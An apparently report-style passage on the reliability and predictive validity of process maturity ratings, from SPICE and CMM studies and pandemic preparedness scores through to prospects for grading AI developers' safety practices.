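Kappa can be very low even when assessors agree on almost everything. Suppose two assessors rate 20 practices as achieved or not achieved. In one organisation, they agree that nine are achieved and nine are not, and each is harsher on one of the remaining two. Kappa is 0.80. In a better-run organisation, they agree that 18 are achieved, and each is again harsher on one of the other two. They still agree on 18 of the 20 practices, but kappa is −0.05. This is because kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and two assessors who each rate 95 per cent of practices as achieved would agree on about 90 per cent by chance.

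A second oddity is worse, because kappa can rise when one assessor is consistently harsher than the other. Suppose the assessors agree on only 12 of 20 practices, six achieved and six not. If each assessor is harsher in four of the eight disagreements, kappa is 0.20. If one assessor is harsher in all eight, kappa is 0.31, because people with different standards are less likely to agree by chance. A study of agreement therefore needs a separate test for bias, such as counting how often each assessor gave the lower rating.

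Researchers call these effects the kappa paradoxes. Ho-Won Jung, who has studied them in software assessments, recommended reporting observed agreement next to kappa, according to *Modeling Communication Perception in Development Teams Using Monte Carlo Methods* (2025). This helps because a reader who sees 90 per cent agreement with a kappa near zero knows that the ratings barely varied. Reporting the full table of ratings is better still, because it also shows bias between raters.

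Agreement can also be measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from the raters. It has several versions. If we number the four ratings from 0 to 3, the version that counts differences in harshness as error gives 0.51 for El Emam and Goldenson's example, almost the same as kappa with quadratic weights. The version that ignores those differences gives 0.66. This second version is adequate if the same two people rate every organisation and the buyer only wants a ranking. It is wrong if different people rate different organisations, because an organisation with a harsher assessor will then look worse.

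Like quadratic weights, the intraclass correlation assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. It will also be low if all the processes are about equally good, however well the assessors agree. That may be why Park and Jung (2003), in *Evaluating interrater agreement with intraclass correlation coefficient in SPICE-based software process assessment*, found that it worked in some, but not all, of the cases where kappa couldn't be used.

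The main advantage of the intraclass correlation is that it can show how much averaging several raters would improve reliability. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a medical study in which raters scored chatbots' answers, the correlation for patient safety was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.49 for the average of three. Even with three raters, about half of the variation in the averages came from the raters.

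### What the SPICE trials found

*Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) has the largest collection of results. It combines four studies from the trials, covering 19 projects in seven European organisations. Professional assessors independently rated 75 process instances, each of which is one process as carried out in one place, such as testing on a particular project. El Emam used 70 of them. He excluded four because the assessors gave every practice the same rating, which left kappa undefined, and one as an outlier because one assessor was extremely biased.

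The median kappa was 0.62, with a quarter of the values at or below 0.44 and a quarter above 0.78. One pair of assessors with a kappa of 0.62, who rated how an organisation integrated and tested its systems, agreed on 75 per cent of the practices. A typical pair in these trials therefore disagreed on about one rating in four, after sitting through the same interviews.

Some of the variation in kappa between assessments is noise. Each kappa is based on only about 20 ratings, so a kappa of 0.62 has a standard error of roughly 0.14. Another 20 ratings by the same people could easily have produced 0.50 or 0.75. Kappa varied more across the trials than noise alone would explain, so some assessments were more reliable than others, but a single kappa is a poor guide to which ones.

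El Emam proposed his quartiles as a benchmark for later studies. Here is how it compares with the scale by Landis and Koch and with another by the statistician Joseph Fleiss, which medical textbooks often use:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Fleiss | El Emam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| 0.42 | Moderate | Intermediate to good | Poor |
| 0.62 | Substantial | Intermediate to good | Moderate |
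| 0.77 | Substantial | Excellent | Substantial |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Excellent | Excellent |

Landis and Koch conceded that their cut-offs were arbitrary. El Emam based his on data, but they only show how an assessment compares with earlier ones. His method rates a quarter of the SPICE assessments as excellent, and would have done so even if all the assessors had been careless. He knew this, but he thought nobody yet had a basis, such as the consequences of a wrong decision, for setting the level of agreement that a particular decision requires. He left the effect of unreliable ratings on decisions to later research.

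El Emam and Goldenson argue that most assessments have a respectable level of agreement, because at least three-quarters of the SPICE results are above 0.40, Fleiss's cut-off for poor agreement between doctors. I would put less weight on this comparison, because a level of disagreement that doctors tolerate may be too high for awarding a contract.

How closely raters need to agree depends on what the ratings are for. If an organisation only wants to find its weaknesses, disagreement over one rating in four does little harm, because the assessors will discuss it and may learn something by doing so. But in an appraisal for selection, one rating can decide the maturity level, as the rating for document control did in the earlier example.

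### Six processes that missed the minimum

Of the 75 process instances, 21 came from one assessment at a British aircraft manufacturer in 1996. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (El Emam, Briand and Smith) describes it in enough detail to show what goes wrong. The assessed department wrote software for the rigs engineers use to test an aircraft's electronics before fitting them. Pairs of assessors, one from inside the company and one from outside, rated 15 processes. The internal assessors had taken a five-day course the week before and didn't rate projects they had worked on.

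The researchers required kappa to be above 0.4 by a margin that chance was unlikely to explain. Nine processes passed, four of them with perfect agreement, and six failed:

| Process | Practices rated | Agreement | Kappa | Pattern of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining systems and software | 13 | 16% | −0.13 | Internal assessor much harsher |
| Quality assurance | 54 | 52% | 0.28 | External assessor harsher |
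| Implementing the software design | 19 | 57% | 0.33 | Neither consistently harsher |
| Defining the standard process | 18 | 50% | 0.37 | External assessor harsher |
| Peer review | 51 | 74% | 0.50 | Neither consistently harsher |
| Integrating and testing software | 18 | 94% | 0.65 | Almost none; the ratings barely varied |

The last process probably shouldn't be counted as a failure. The assessors agreed on nearly all the ratings, but there were too few ratings, with too little variation, for the test to rule out a low kappa.

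Three of the other five failures came from systematic bias, in which one assessor consistently rated lower than the other. For maintenance, the harsher assessor was an insider, the company's chief systems designer, but for quality assurance and defining the standard process it was an outsider, the same person both times. A buyer therefore can't assume that insiders are generous and mark their ratings down.

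When assessors disagree, it isn't always clear which one is wrong. The internal assessor for quality assurance defended his higher ratings by saying that he knew things the interviewees hadn't mentioned. El Emam and colleagues took this as bias towards the organisation. It could equally mean that the interviews had missed some evidence, in which case the lower ratings were less accurate. Agreement studies can't show which assessor was right, because they compare assessors with each other and have no independent record of what the organisation does.

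Usually only one pair of assessors in the study rated each process, so a low kappa for peer review may reflect that pair rather than the difficulty of rating peer review. To separate the two, several pairs would have to rate the same processes. El Emam and Goldenson describe a statistical method for this, generalisability theory, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from the assessors, the questionnaire and other sources. Nobody had applied it to process assessments when they wrote in 1999.

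### Later trials and the cost of disagreement

Later trials found higher agreement. *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (Fusaro, El Emam and Smith, 1997) found generally high agreement on the individual practices that determine capability, with one exception. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) then tested a revised draft of the standard on 40 process instances at the French drug company Sanofi. Weighted kappa was between 0.60 and 0.86 for the five attributes up to Level 3, and 0.70 for the capability levels worked out from them.

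The figure for levels is the most useful of these because buyers see levels rather than attribute ratings. It falls in the middle of the range for the attributes, so disagreements about attributes didn't lead to much larger disagreements about levels. These kappas are weighted, so comparing them with El Emam's unweighted quartiles would be misleading. All 40 pairs of ratings also came from the same two people, experienced outsiders who had worked together before, which is close to the best case for agreement.

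For the same two assessments, El Emam, Simon and colleagues (1998), in *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments*, recorded how long the pair of raters took to settle their final ratings. The raters had initially agreed exactly on an average of 71 per cent of the attributes, or between three and four out of five per process. This suggests weaker agreement than the weighted kappas do.

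For organisation-wide processes, such as providing skilled staff, a pair of assessors took about 70 person-minutes to reach a final rating when their level of agreement was average. They tended to take about 25 fewer person-minutes for each additional attribute they agreed on. For processes on individual projects, they took about 38 person-minutes whether they agreed or not. The organisation-wide link between agreement and time comes from only ten instances and one pair of assessors, so it needs confirmation.

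The researchers also checked whether the pair had reached agreement by spending longer gathering evidence, which would have cancelled out the saving. Spending longer was weakly associated with less agreement (a correlation of −0.29). The assessors apparently gathered more evidence where they felt unsure, and later disagreed about those processes. An appraisal team could record how long it spends on each process, since the ratings that take longest are likely to be the least reliable.

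### What makes assessors disagree

El Emam, Simon and colleagues give three reasons why assessors disagree. They may have understood or recorded the evidence differently, they may be unable to tell adjacent ratings apart, or one of them may have stricter standards. Comparing notes before rating would help with differences over evidence, and clearer descriptions of the ratings would help assessors tell them apart. An organiser could find out which assessors are stricter by having them all rate the same practice cases.

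Merging neighbouring ratings is another possible remedy when assessors confuse them, but the results are mixed. At the aircraft manufacturer, reducing four ratings to two raised kappa from 0.33 to 0.68 for implementing the software design, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.19 for quality assurance. At Sanofi, agreement was higher with four ratings than with two or three for most attributes. Merging also loses information, so it makes sense only where a trial has shown that assessors can't distinguish two ratings.

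Assessors have their own views about what matters. At a SPICE meeting in Mexico in October 1996, 26 of them rated the influence of 23 factors on reliability. El Emam and Goldenson report what share considered each factor highly influential:

| Factor | Share of assessors |
|---|---|
| Lead assessor's experience of assessments | 92% |
| Lead assessor's knowledge of the standard | 88% |
| Clarity of the process definitions | 85% |
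| How well the assessment procedure is defined | 77% |
| Amount of evidence collected | 62% |
| Number of projects assessed | 36% |
| Size of the team | 32% |
| Capability of the processes being assessed | 20% |
| Whether assessors are internal or external | 12% |

A comparison made during a training course gives some support to the top answer. People who had never carried out an assessment gave quite different ratings from experienced assessors. One assessment seemed to be enough experience, since people who had done more didn't give substantially different ratings from those who had done only one.

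Only three of the 26 thought it mattered much whether assessors came from inside or outside, yet differences between an insider and an outsider accounted for half of the failures at the aircraft manufacturer. El Emam notes that assessors tend to agree more about high-capability processes, probably because these leave more documents to look at. Ratings are therefore least reliable for organisations with weak processes, which are the ones a regulator most needs to identify. Assessors agreed more about weak processes when they waited until they had seen all the evidence than when they rated each process straight after examining it. The timing made no difference for stronger processes.

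The survey is useful as a list of things to check, but its ranking is only the opinion of people who attended a meeting about the standard. They had an obvious reason to think expertise like theirs was important.

### CMMI and newer maturity models

Nearly all of this research concerns ISO/IEC 15504. For CMMI, the only published figure seems to be one that Jung and Goldenson mention in an appendix. Two teams working in parallel on a pilot appraisal that covered everything up to Level 5 differed on five of 79 goals. All five disagreements arose because the teams had trouble interpreting new material in the model.

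Agreement on 94 per cent of the goals is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without the full table. If the teams had agreed that all 74 other goals were satisfied, kappa would be about zero. If they had agreed that ten of those 74 were not satisfied, it would be about 0.76. Under the staged rule, a single one of the five disagreements could change the level. One pilot in 2002 is very little evidence for a method that assessors have since used tens of thousands of times.

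Few studies since 2010 have measured rater agreement on other maturity models, and in those the raters typically assess their own organization. *Assessing m-Learning Adoption in Higher Education* (2021) used 17 raters at two universities, who answered questions about their own institution. Kappa ranged from 0.45 to 0.85 at one university and from 0.43 to 0.79 at the other. These values show how far colleagues agreed with each other, but outside assessors might disagree with all of them.

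*An Architecture Process Maturity Model of Software Product Line Engineering* (2015) uses Kendall's W alongside kappa. W measures whether raters put items in the same order, so it can be perfect even when one rater is much harsher than another. Both works describe a kappa of 0 as complete disagreement, but it means agreement no better than chance. Both also use El Emam's quartiles as a fixed standard for good and bad agreement, although he had intended to revise them as more data came in.

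A better recent study is *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a maturity model for AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. The maturity model grades one released version of an agent rather than the company behind it. A panel of three language models reads a set of files from the release and rates up to 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent can be interrupted. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7.

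When a new panel judged the same dossiers, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same (kappa 0.79). For 22 of the releases, Naik and colleagues also compared panels that had judged two versions of the dossier, which in most cases contained different files. Only 11 of the 22 levels matched, and kappa fell to 0.09. For nine releases, they moved the files about safeguards to the front of the selection, and 23 of 54 safety ratings changed.

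The first comparison resembles a SPICE study, in which everyone sees the same evidence. The second is closer to a repeated appraisal, in which a new team collects its own evidence. The gap between them suggests that choosing the evidence can cause far more disagreement than rating it. Human assessors may disagree less, because they can ask for missing documents, which these judges could not do. The judges also came from a single family of models, and nearly all the releases were rated 0 or 1, which makes kappa unstable. But no comparable figures exist for human assessors, because the SPICE researchers always gave both groups the same interviews and documents.

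## Whether higher levels go with better results

Raters can agree perfectly on a rating that is unrelated to results. El Emam and Goldenson imagine measuring children's intelligence by how far they can throw a stone. The distances would be much the same from one day to the next, so the measure would be reliable, but few people would accept that it measured intelligence. Anyone who uses a maturity level to choose a supplier also needs it to have predictive validity, meaning that it correlates with the later results they care about.

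A level can predict results only if the practices in the model improve results and the level accurately shows how far an organisation follows them. When researchers find no link between levels and results, they can't tell which condition failed. El Emam and Goldenson think this makes no practical difference, because people always use the practices and the rating together. But it matters to someone designing a model, who has to know whether to change the practices or train the assessors better.

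The CMM's makers predicted that organisations at higher levels would come closer to their cost and schedule targets, vary less around those targets, and have better targets. When El Emam and Goldenson reviewed the research in 1999, they knew of no study that had shown the drop in variation. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about disasters, because an organisation's worst result depends on how much its results vary as well as on their average.

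### Cost and schedule on Air Force contracts

Some of the best outcome data come from US Air Force contracts, because all the contractors had to report cost and schedule in the same format. Flowe and Thordahl compared these records with the contractors' CMM levels in a 1994 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. El Emam and Goldenson later reanalysed 25 of the thesis's observations, keeping only projects that assessors had examined when they set the contractor's level.

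The thesis measured cost with an index, the budgeted value of the work done divided by its actual cost. An index of 1 is on target, and 0.5 means that the work cost twice its budget. These figures come from the data that El Emam and Goldenson print:

| CMM level | Observations | Median distance from 1 | Lowest index | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 2.05 |
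| 3 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 1.13 |

The difference is large even without the three observations at Level 1. Every observation at Level 2 was further from its cost target than eight of the eleven at Level 3. Results also varied less at Level 3, as predicted. The worst overrun at Level 3 was 26 per cent, while one project at Level 2 cost nearly three times its budget.

The statistical result depends on what counts as success. If a higher index is always better, there was no significant link between levels and cost (p = 0.17) and only weak evidence of one with schedule (p = 0.07). El Emam and Goldenson argued that the CMM is meant to produce results close to target, so they also counted finishing far under budget as a miss. On that measure, the evidence of a link was very strong for cost (p = 0.0001) and still weak for schedule (p = 0.098). Their reading of the CMM is right, but a buyer may not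 mind paying half the expected price, as happened with one Level 2 project.

The p-values also overstate the evidence, because the observations aren't independent. A project counted twice if assessors rated it twice, and one contractor could supply several projects. The cost data covered the twelve months around each assessment, so some of the results came before the rating they were supposed to test.

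For a buyer or regulator, the biggest limitation is that El Emam and Goldenson left out every rating from the government's software capability evaluations of bidders. They were interested in improvement and knew that these evaluations and appraisals for improvement can give different results for the same organisation. Their result is therefore evidence only about levels from appraisals for improvement.

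### Surveys and studies of single firms

Most other studies relied on people's reports of their own organisations' results. In a 1995 survey by Goldenson and Herbsleb, people from organisations at higher CMM levels more often rated their organisation's performance as good or excellent on schedule, quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and morale. The difference for meeting budgets wasn't significant, although cost had the strongest link to CMM level in the Air Force data. Respondents to a survey by Herbsleb and colleagues also reported that improvements under the CMM had significantly reduced defects.

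*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) compared 30 software products from one large IT firm, which removes many of the differences between companies. Higher maturity took extra work but went with better quality. The better quality saved more time and effort than the extra work added, so the more mature projects took less of both overall.

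Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, studied an outcome closer to safety. They analysed 7,545 defects from a twenty-year effort to build an inventory system, during which the firm rose from Level 1 to Level 5. They counted a defect as severe if it crashed the system or stopped an important function from working. Among defects that testers found before the customer accepted the software, each extra level lowered the chance that a defect was severe by about 2.7 percentage points, against an average of 58 per cent. Among defects that users found later, the coefficient implies a fall of roughly 14 points per level, against an average of 61 per cent.

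This is encouraging, because process improvement could easily have removed only the trivial defects. Something like that seems to have happened at Hewlett-Packard, where a nine-year programme cut defect density sixfold but critical and serious errors only 2.5-fold. However, the inventory firm's level rose while its staff were gaining experience with the system and probably getting better tools, so the study can't fully separate the effect of maturity from that of other changes over time. The benefit was also smaller when the customer's requirements were ambiguous. AI developers may gain less for the same reason, since nobody can yet specify precisely what a safe model would do.

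Much of this evidence may also come from one company. The defect data came from the systems integration division of a large IT corporation, and Harter and Slaughter used twelve years of records from a division with the same description. If it is the same division, the papers are repeated analyses of one company's success.

For ISO/IEC 15504, El Emam and Birk (2000) compared capability levels from real assessments with project performance reported in a questionnaire. The results cover four processes (requirements, design, coding, and integration and testing) and six performance measures, giving 24 possible links between capability and performance. In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, eight of the 24 links appeared, five of them involving design. In smaller organisations only one appeared, about as many as chance would produce. Other studies conflict on whether size matters, and in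 one of them standard processes helped small organisations but not large ones.

A single level for the whole organisation would have hidden how much design mattered. If the same is true of AI developers, one or two processes may account for most of the link between practices and results. A rating that averages those processes with twenty others would then predict results less well than ratings of those processes alone.

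The largest reported gains come from some of the weakest data. Capers Jones reported that clients who rose from the bottom to the top of his consultancy's own seven-level scale raised productivity by 350 per cent and cut defects by 90 per cent. Many clients had never recorded their effort, so Jones's firm asked project teams to reconstruct it from memory, and it estimated missing defect counts from similar companies. McGarry and colleagues, by contrast, had measurements from 15 projects in one organisation. They found differences in the expected direction but no strong evidence of a link between level and results.

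### Selection, causes and the top two levels

Nearly all the published case studies report success. Organisations that failed to improve rarely publicise it, and many couldn't document it because low-level organisations seldom keep records of effort or defects. Of 300 measurement programmes that companies had started since 1980, fewer than 75 counted as successful in 1990.

Missing records can also make a real link look weaker. If only fairly mature organisations have data, a study compares them with slightly more mature ones, and the correlation shrinks. So better sampling might not lower the estimates.

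Better-run firms may be more likely to seek an appraisal, reach a high level and deliver on time, even if the practices being rated contribute little to their performance. Skilled staff and good tools also improve results, and few studies of maturity levels account for them. El Emam and Goldenson conclude that none of the studies they reviewed shows that maturity caused the better performance.

A maturity level can help a buyer choose between suppliers even if it only identifies well-run companies and the practices it requires don't themselves improve results. But if a regulator orders every company to reach Level 3, the order will reduce harm only if the practices themselves do. Such an order could also destroy the link between higher levels and better results, because badly run companies would adopt the practices just to comply.

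The evidence is thinnest at Levels 4 and 5. The reanalysed Air Force data stop at Level 3. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 Level 5 projects, but the projects came from only four organisations, and the study had no lower-level projects for comparison. Two studies suggest that the reductions in defects and effort get smaller as maturity rises, though this could be because defects can't fall below zero. The ratings are also doubtful at these levels. When El Emam and Jung surveyed the lead assessors of 57 assessments, the assessors doubted that their ratings were consistent, especially at Levels 4 and 5.

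El Emam and Goldenson judge that higher capability tends to go with better performance. Goldenson worked for the institute that created the CMM and co-wrote one of the surveys, so he wasn't a neutral reviewer. But the direction of the results is consistent enough that their judgment is probably right for ordinary software projects.

### How unreliable ratings hide a real link

Random error in a rating hides part of any link between the rating and results, and so does random error in the measure of results. This effect is called attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out its size in 1904:

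observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome measure)

Reliability runs from 0 (all random error) to 1 (no random error). Suppose the true correlation between maturity and results is 0.5, the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.7. Researchers would then observe a correlation of about 0.32, which is 0.5 multiplied by the square root of 0.6 × 0.7. Maturity would seem to account for only about 10 per cent of the variation in results, when it really accounts for 25 per cent. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would be observed as about 0.65.

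Weaker correlations also take more data to detect. Researchers need about 29 organisations for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and more than 70 for a correlation of 0.32. A study of 15 projects, like McGarry's, could easily miss a link that exists.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but they need good figures for both reliabilities. The kappas from the SPICE trials would probably be too high for this, because both raters saw the same evidence.

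The formula assumes that errors in the rating are unrelated to errors in measuring the outcome. In a survey, an enthusiastic manager may overrate both the firm's practices and its results, which creates a false correlation. Inflated levels can also weaken a real correlation by giving good and bad firms the same grade. Therefore, neither a weak correlation nor a strong one from self-reports is good evidence of whether practices matter.

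### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Software studies mostly concern everyday results such as cost and defects. The best example of a maturity rating that can be tested against a rare disaster is the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which the World Health Organization uses to rate how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Assessors score 49 indicators from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*), so the JEE is in effect a maturity model for countries. Governments volunteer for it, and outside experts check the scores. It is meant to help a country track its own progress, but people have also used it to compare countries.

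The Global Health Security Index, which two American non-profit groups developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit, rates 195 countries from public information. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that the index agreed closely with the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), with a correlation of 0.82. Countries with higher scores had somewhat more COVID-19 deaths per head by July 2020 (correlations of 0.37 for the JEE and 0.31 for the index), but neither rating predicted deaths once the researchers allowed for other factors, of which the share of people over 65 mattered most. The scores were also poor predictors of how soon a country detected its first case, which depended mainly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

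This result may mean that the index consistently measures the wrong thing, as in El Emam and Goldenson's stone-throwing example, or the death counts may be at fault. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute most of the result to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics in the countries with high scores. The result also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the major EU countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between the index and death rates was +0.52 early in the pandemic, absent by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

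Undercounting could be enough to reverse the result, because a well-prepared country counts more of its dead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that rich countries reported about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. They then calculated how death rates over roughly the first 300 days differed for a JEE score 10 per cent higher, allowing for national income:

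| Measure of deaths | Ratio of death rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.06 | 0.93–1.21 |
| Estimated total deaths | 0.92 | 0.81–1.05 |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 0.85 | 0.75–0.97 |

Every row uses the same scores, but the association with better preparation ranges from slightly more deaths to 15 per cent fewer. The estimate of total deaths is the weak point because it comes from a statistical model that fills gaps in the data using other facts about each country. If those facts are correlated with preparedness, the model may itself produce part of the link between preparedness and deaths. The link between the index and undercounting disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues checked it against two other sets of estimates. One of the researchers also works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

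Even if prepared countries did have fewer deaths, their preparations may not be the reason. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared scores on the index with excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal trend, in 59 countries with complete monthly records. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years wasn't significant. They conclude that the index mainly reflects a country's general capacity. The same problem arises when well-run firms are the ones that seek appraisals. However, splitting the 59 countries into two groups would weaken even a real link.

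JEE scores track deaths from familiar diseases better than deaths from COVID-19. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, compared 91 countries, adjusting for age, access to health care and several other differences. Each extra percentage point on the JEE went with about 3 per cent fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019. Higher scores went with more COVID-19 deaths after three months and had no significant link with them after six or twelve. Lee and colleagues likewise found that higher scores went with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia but not from COVID-19.

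Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons. The JEE mostly measures whether policies and systems exist, and less how good they are or whether a country could expand them quickly. In the pandemic, many decisions also passed from health agencies to politicians, who had to act fast on uncertain science. These explanations are plausible, but the study used reported COVID-19 deaths, so undercounting could explain part of the contrast.

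### Ratings meant to warn of rare catastrophes

Researchers have pandemic results from more than 90 rated countries, and they still disagree about whether higher scores went with more deaths or fewer. Anyone testing a rating of AI developers against catastrophes would have far less data. Suppose six highly rated developers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and six poorly rated ones each have a 2 per cent chance. The rating would be excellent, since it separates companies whose risks differ fourfold. But there is about a 47 per cent chance that none of them would cause a catastrophe in five years, which would leave researchers with nothing to compare.

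A record without catastrophes would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If twelve developers went five years without one, those 60 company-years would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only an average risk above about 5 per cent per company per year. A risk near that level would be unacceptable, and so would waiting for enough catastrophes to estimate it better.

Researchers therefore have to test ratings against more frequent events that could lead to a catastrophe. For example, outsiders could plant dangerous abilities in a model and count how many the developer's testers find, or measure how long hired attackers need to get past the developer's safeguards. They could do this several times a year at every company.

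Incidents that companies report themselves are a worse measure of results, for the same reason that reported COVID-19 deaths are. A developer that watches its models closely will find and report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a good rating could appear to predict bad results. Outsiders should set the same task for every developer and count the failures.

A substitute outcome also has to resemble the catastrophe it stands in for. Hewlett-Packard reduced ordinary defects much faster than serious ones, and the JEE predicted deaths from familiar diseases better than it predicted reported deaths from a new one. A developer's record on routine complaints or common misuse may be just as poor a guide to how it would handle a model with an unexpected ability. Jain and colleagues recommend simulation exercises and reviews of real emergencies to measure what countries can actually do. An exercise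 for an AI developer could present its staff with an unfamiliar danger a few days before a release, when they have the strongest reason to ignore it.

Researchers could then check whether highly rated developers do better in these exercises. Good results in the exercises would not settle whether a developer is also less likely to cause a catastrophe, so raters should state which exercise results their ratings predict and not give a probability of disaster.

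## What the reliability studies predict for ratings of AI developers

No published study has measured how often independent raters disagree when grading AI developers' safety practices. A forecast therefore has to start from studies of software organisations and other subjects, then adjust for how AI developers differ from them. Nobody has measured the effects of those differences, so the adjustments are inferences.

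### How AI developers differ from earlier subjects

Raters of AI developers mostly work from published documents, whereas assessors who visited a software contractor could interview its engineers and ask for a missing record. Two people who read the same policy should agree fairly well on whether it mentions outside testing. They will probably agree less on how well the company tests, because they have to decide how to interpret what the policy leaves out. Developers can probably also inflate their ratings more easily than contractors could. A contractor that wanted to look better than it was had to coach staff and produce records for each sampled project, while a developer only has to publish a better policy.

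Best practice for AI safety is also unsettled. METR found that published safety policies share many elements but that each takes its own approach to managing risk. The two teams in the CMMI pilot disagreed only about new material, and for an AI developer nearly all the material would be new. Raters are therefore likely to agree less than they did in the SPICE trials, especially at the top of the scale, where they have no accepted example to compare a company with. Unclear standards should also make ratings easier to inflate, as they did at CMMI's top levels.

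Contractors took about two years to move up a maturity level, but AI developers change their models and policies within months. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the Future of Life Institute had already chosen the companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. Two raters who work a few months apart may be assessing different practices, so their scores could differ even if they applied identical standards. A developer can also keep a good grade after it stops following the practices that the grade was based on.

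One panel can grade all of the frontier developers, because there are only about a dozen, whereas no single panel could grade the thousands of organisations that CMMI covers. Using one panel should make comparisons more reliable, because a harsh reviewer then lowers every company's grade. But a dozen companies are too few to estimate precisely how well reviewers agree. For example, in *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven mechanisms for governing AI models on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.74. Agreement on one more would have raised it to 0.87. Reviewers also know the big AI companies by reputation before they read any evidence, which probably makes their grades more consistent without making them more accurate.

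Safeguards for AI have to improve as the models do. A contractor could write similar software for years with the same practices and be no worse off, but an AI developer that kept the same security for its model weights would become less safe, because each new model would be more dangerous if stolen. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. If the requirements for each maturity level stayed fixed, the same rating would therefore indicate less safety over time, even if no company changed its practices. Requirements that rose with capability would avoid this, but raters would then also have to judge what each model can do, which would give them more to disagree about.

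Grades for AI developers should be less inflated than CMMI ratings, because organisations choose and pay the firms that appraise them for CMMI, whereas AI developers don't commission their grades. But outside raters can have their own leanings. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. If the reviewers were equally harsh on every company, the ranking wouldn't change. However, like-minded reviewers will agree with one another more than a mixed panel would, so even high agreement wouldn't show that the grades were fair.

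Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models' weights. If it does, all seven reviewers could be making the same mistake, and no measure of agreement would reveal it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this explanation of Mistral's grade. It scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and Mistral was among the bottom three even though developers with open models tended to score higher than those with closed ones.

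### How closely experts agree when they judge AI

The same transparency index has the best figures on agreement between people who rate AI developers. It records whether a company discloses each of 100 things, such as how much energy it used to train its main model. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers independently scored ten companies and agreed on 85.2 per cent of the answers (kappa 0.67). In 2025, two scorers agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 answers. The 2023 kappa is slightly above the SPICE median of 0.62, although yes-or-no answers aren't strictly comparable with ratings on a four-point scale.

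Raters seem to agree more when a rubric's anchors are clear. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two coders rated 11 benchmarks on eight dimensions, using a rubric fixed in advance and quoting evidence for their scores. They agreed on 81 of 88 ratings (kappa 0.85). Kappa was lowest, at 0.58, on the dimension where they had the most trouble deciding which anchor applied.

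In both projects, raters could largely look up the answers. Agreement is much lower when experts judge quality, as the reviewers for the AI Safety Index do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They had a rubric that described each score from 1 to 5 and practised using it together for 90 minutes. The reliability of a single rater was still only 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated, and 0.27 overall. Averaging all three raters' scores increased the overall reliability to 0.53. The psychiatrists disagreed especially widely over suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

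Much of the disagreement came from different standards. Psychiatrist A was satisfied that a reply made the chatbot's limits clear if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Psychiatrist C gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. C gave a 2 on this criterion to 96 per cent of the replies that A gave a 4. Both standards are defensible, so more practice with the rubric might not have made the two agree.

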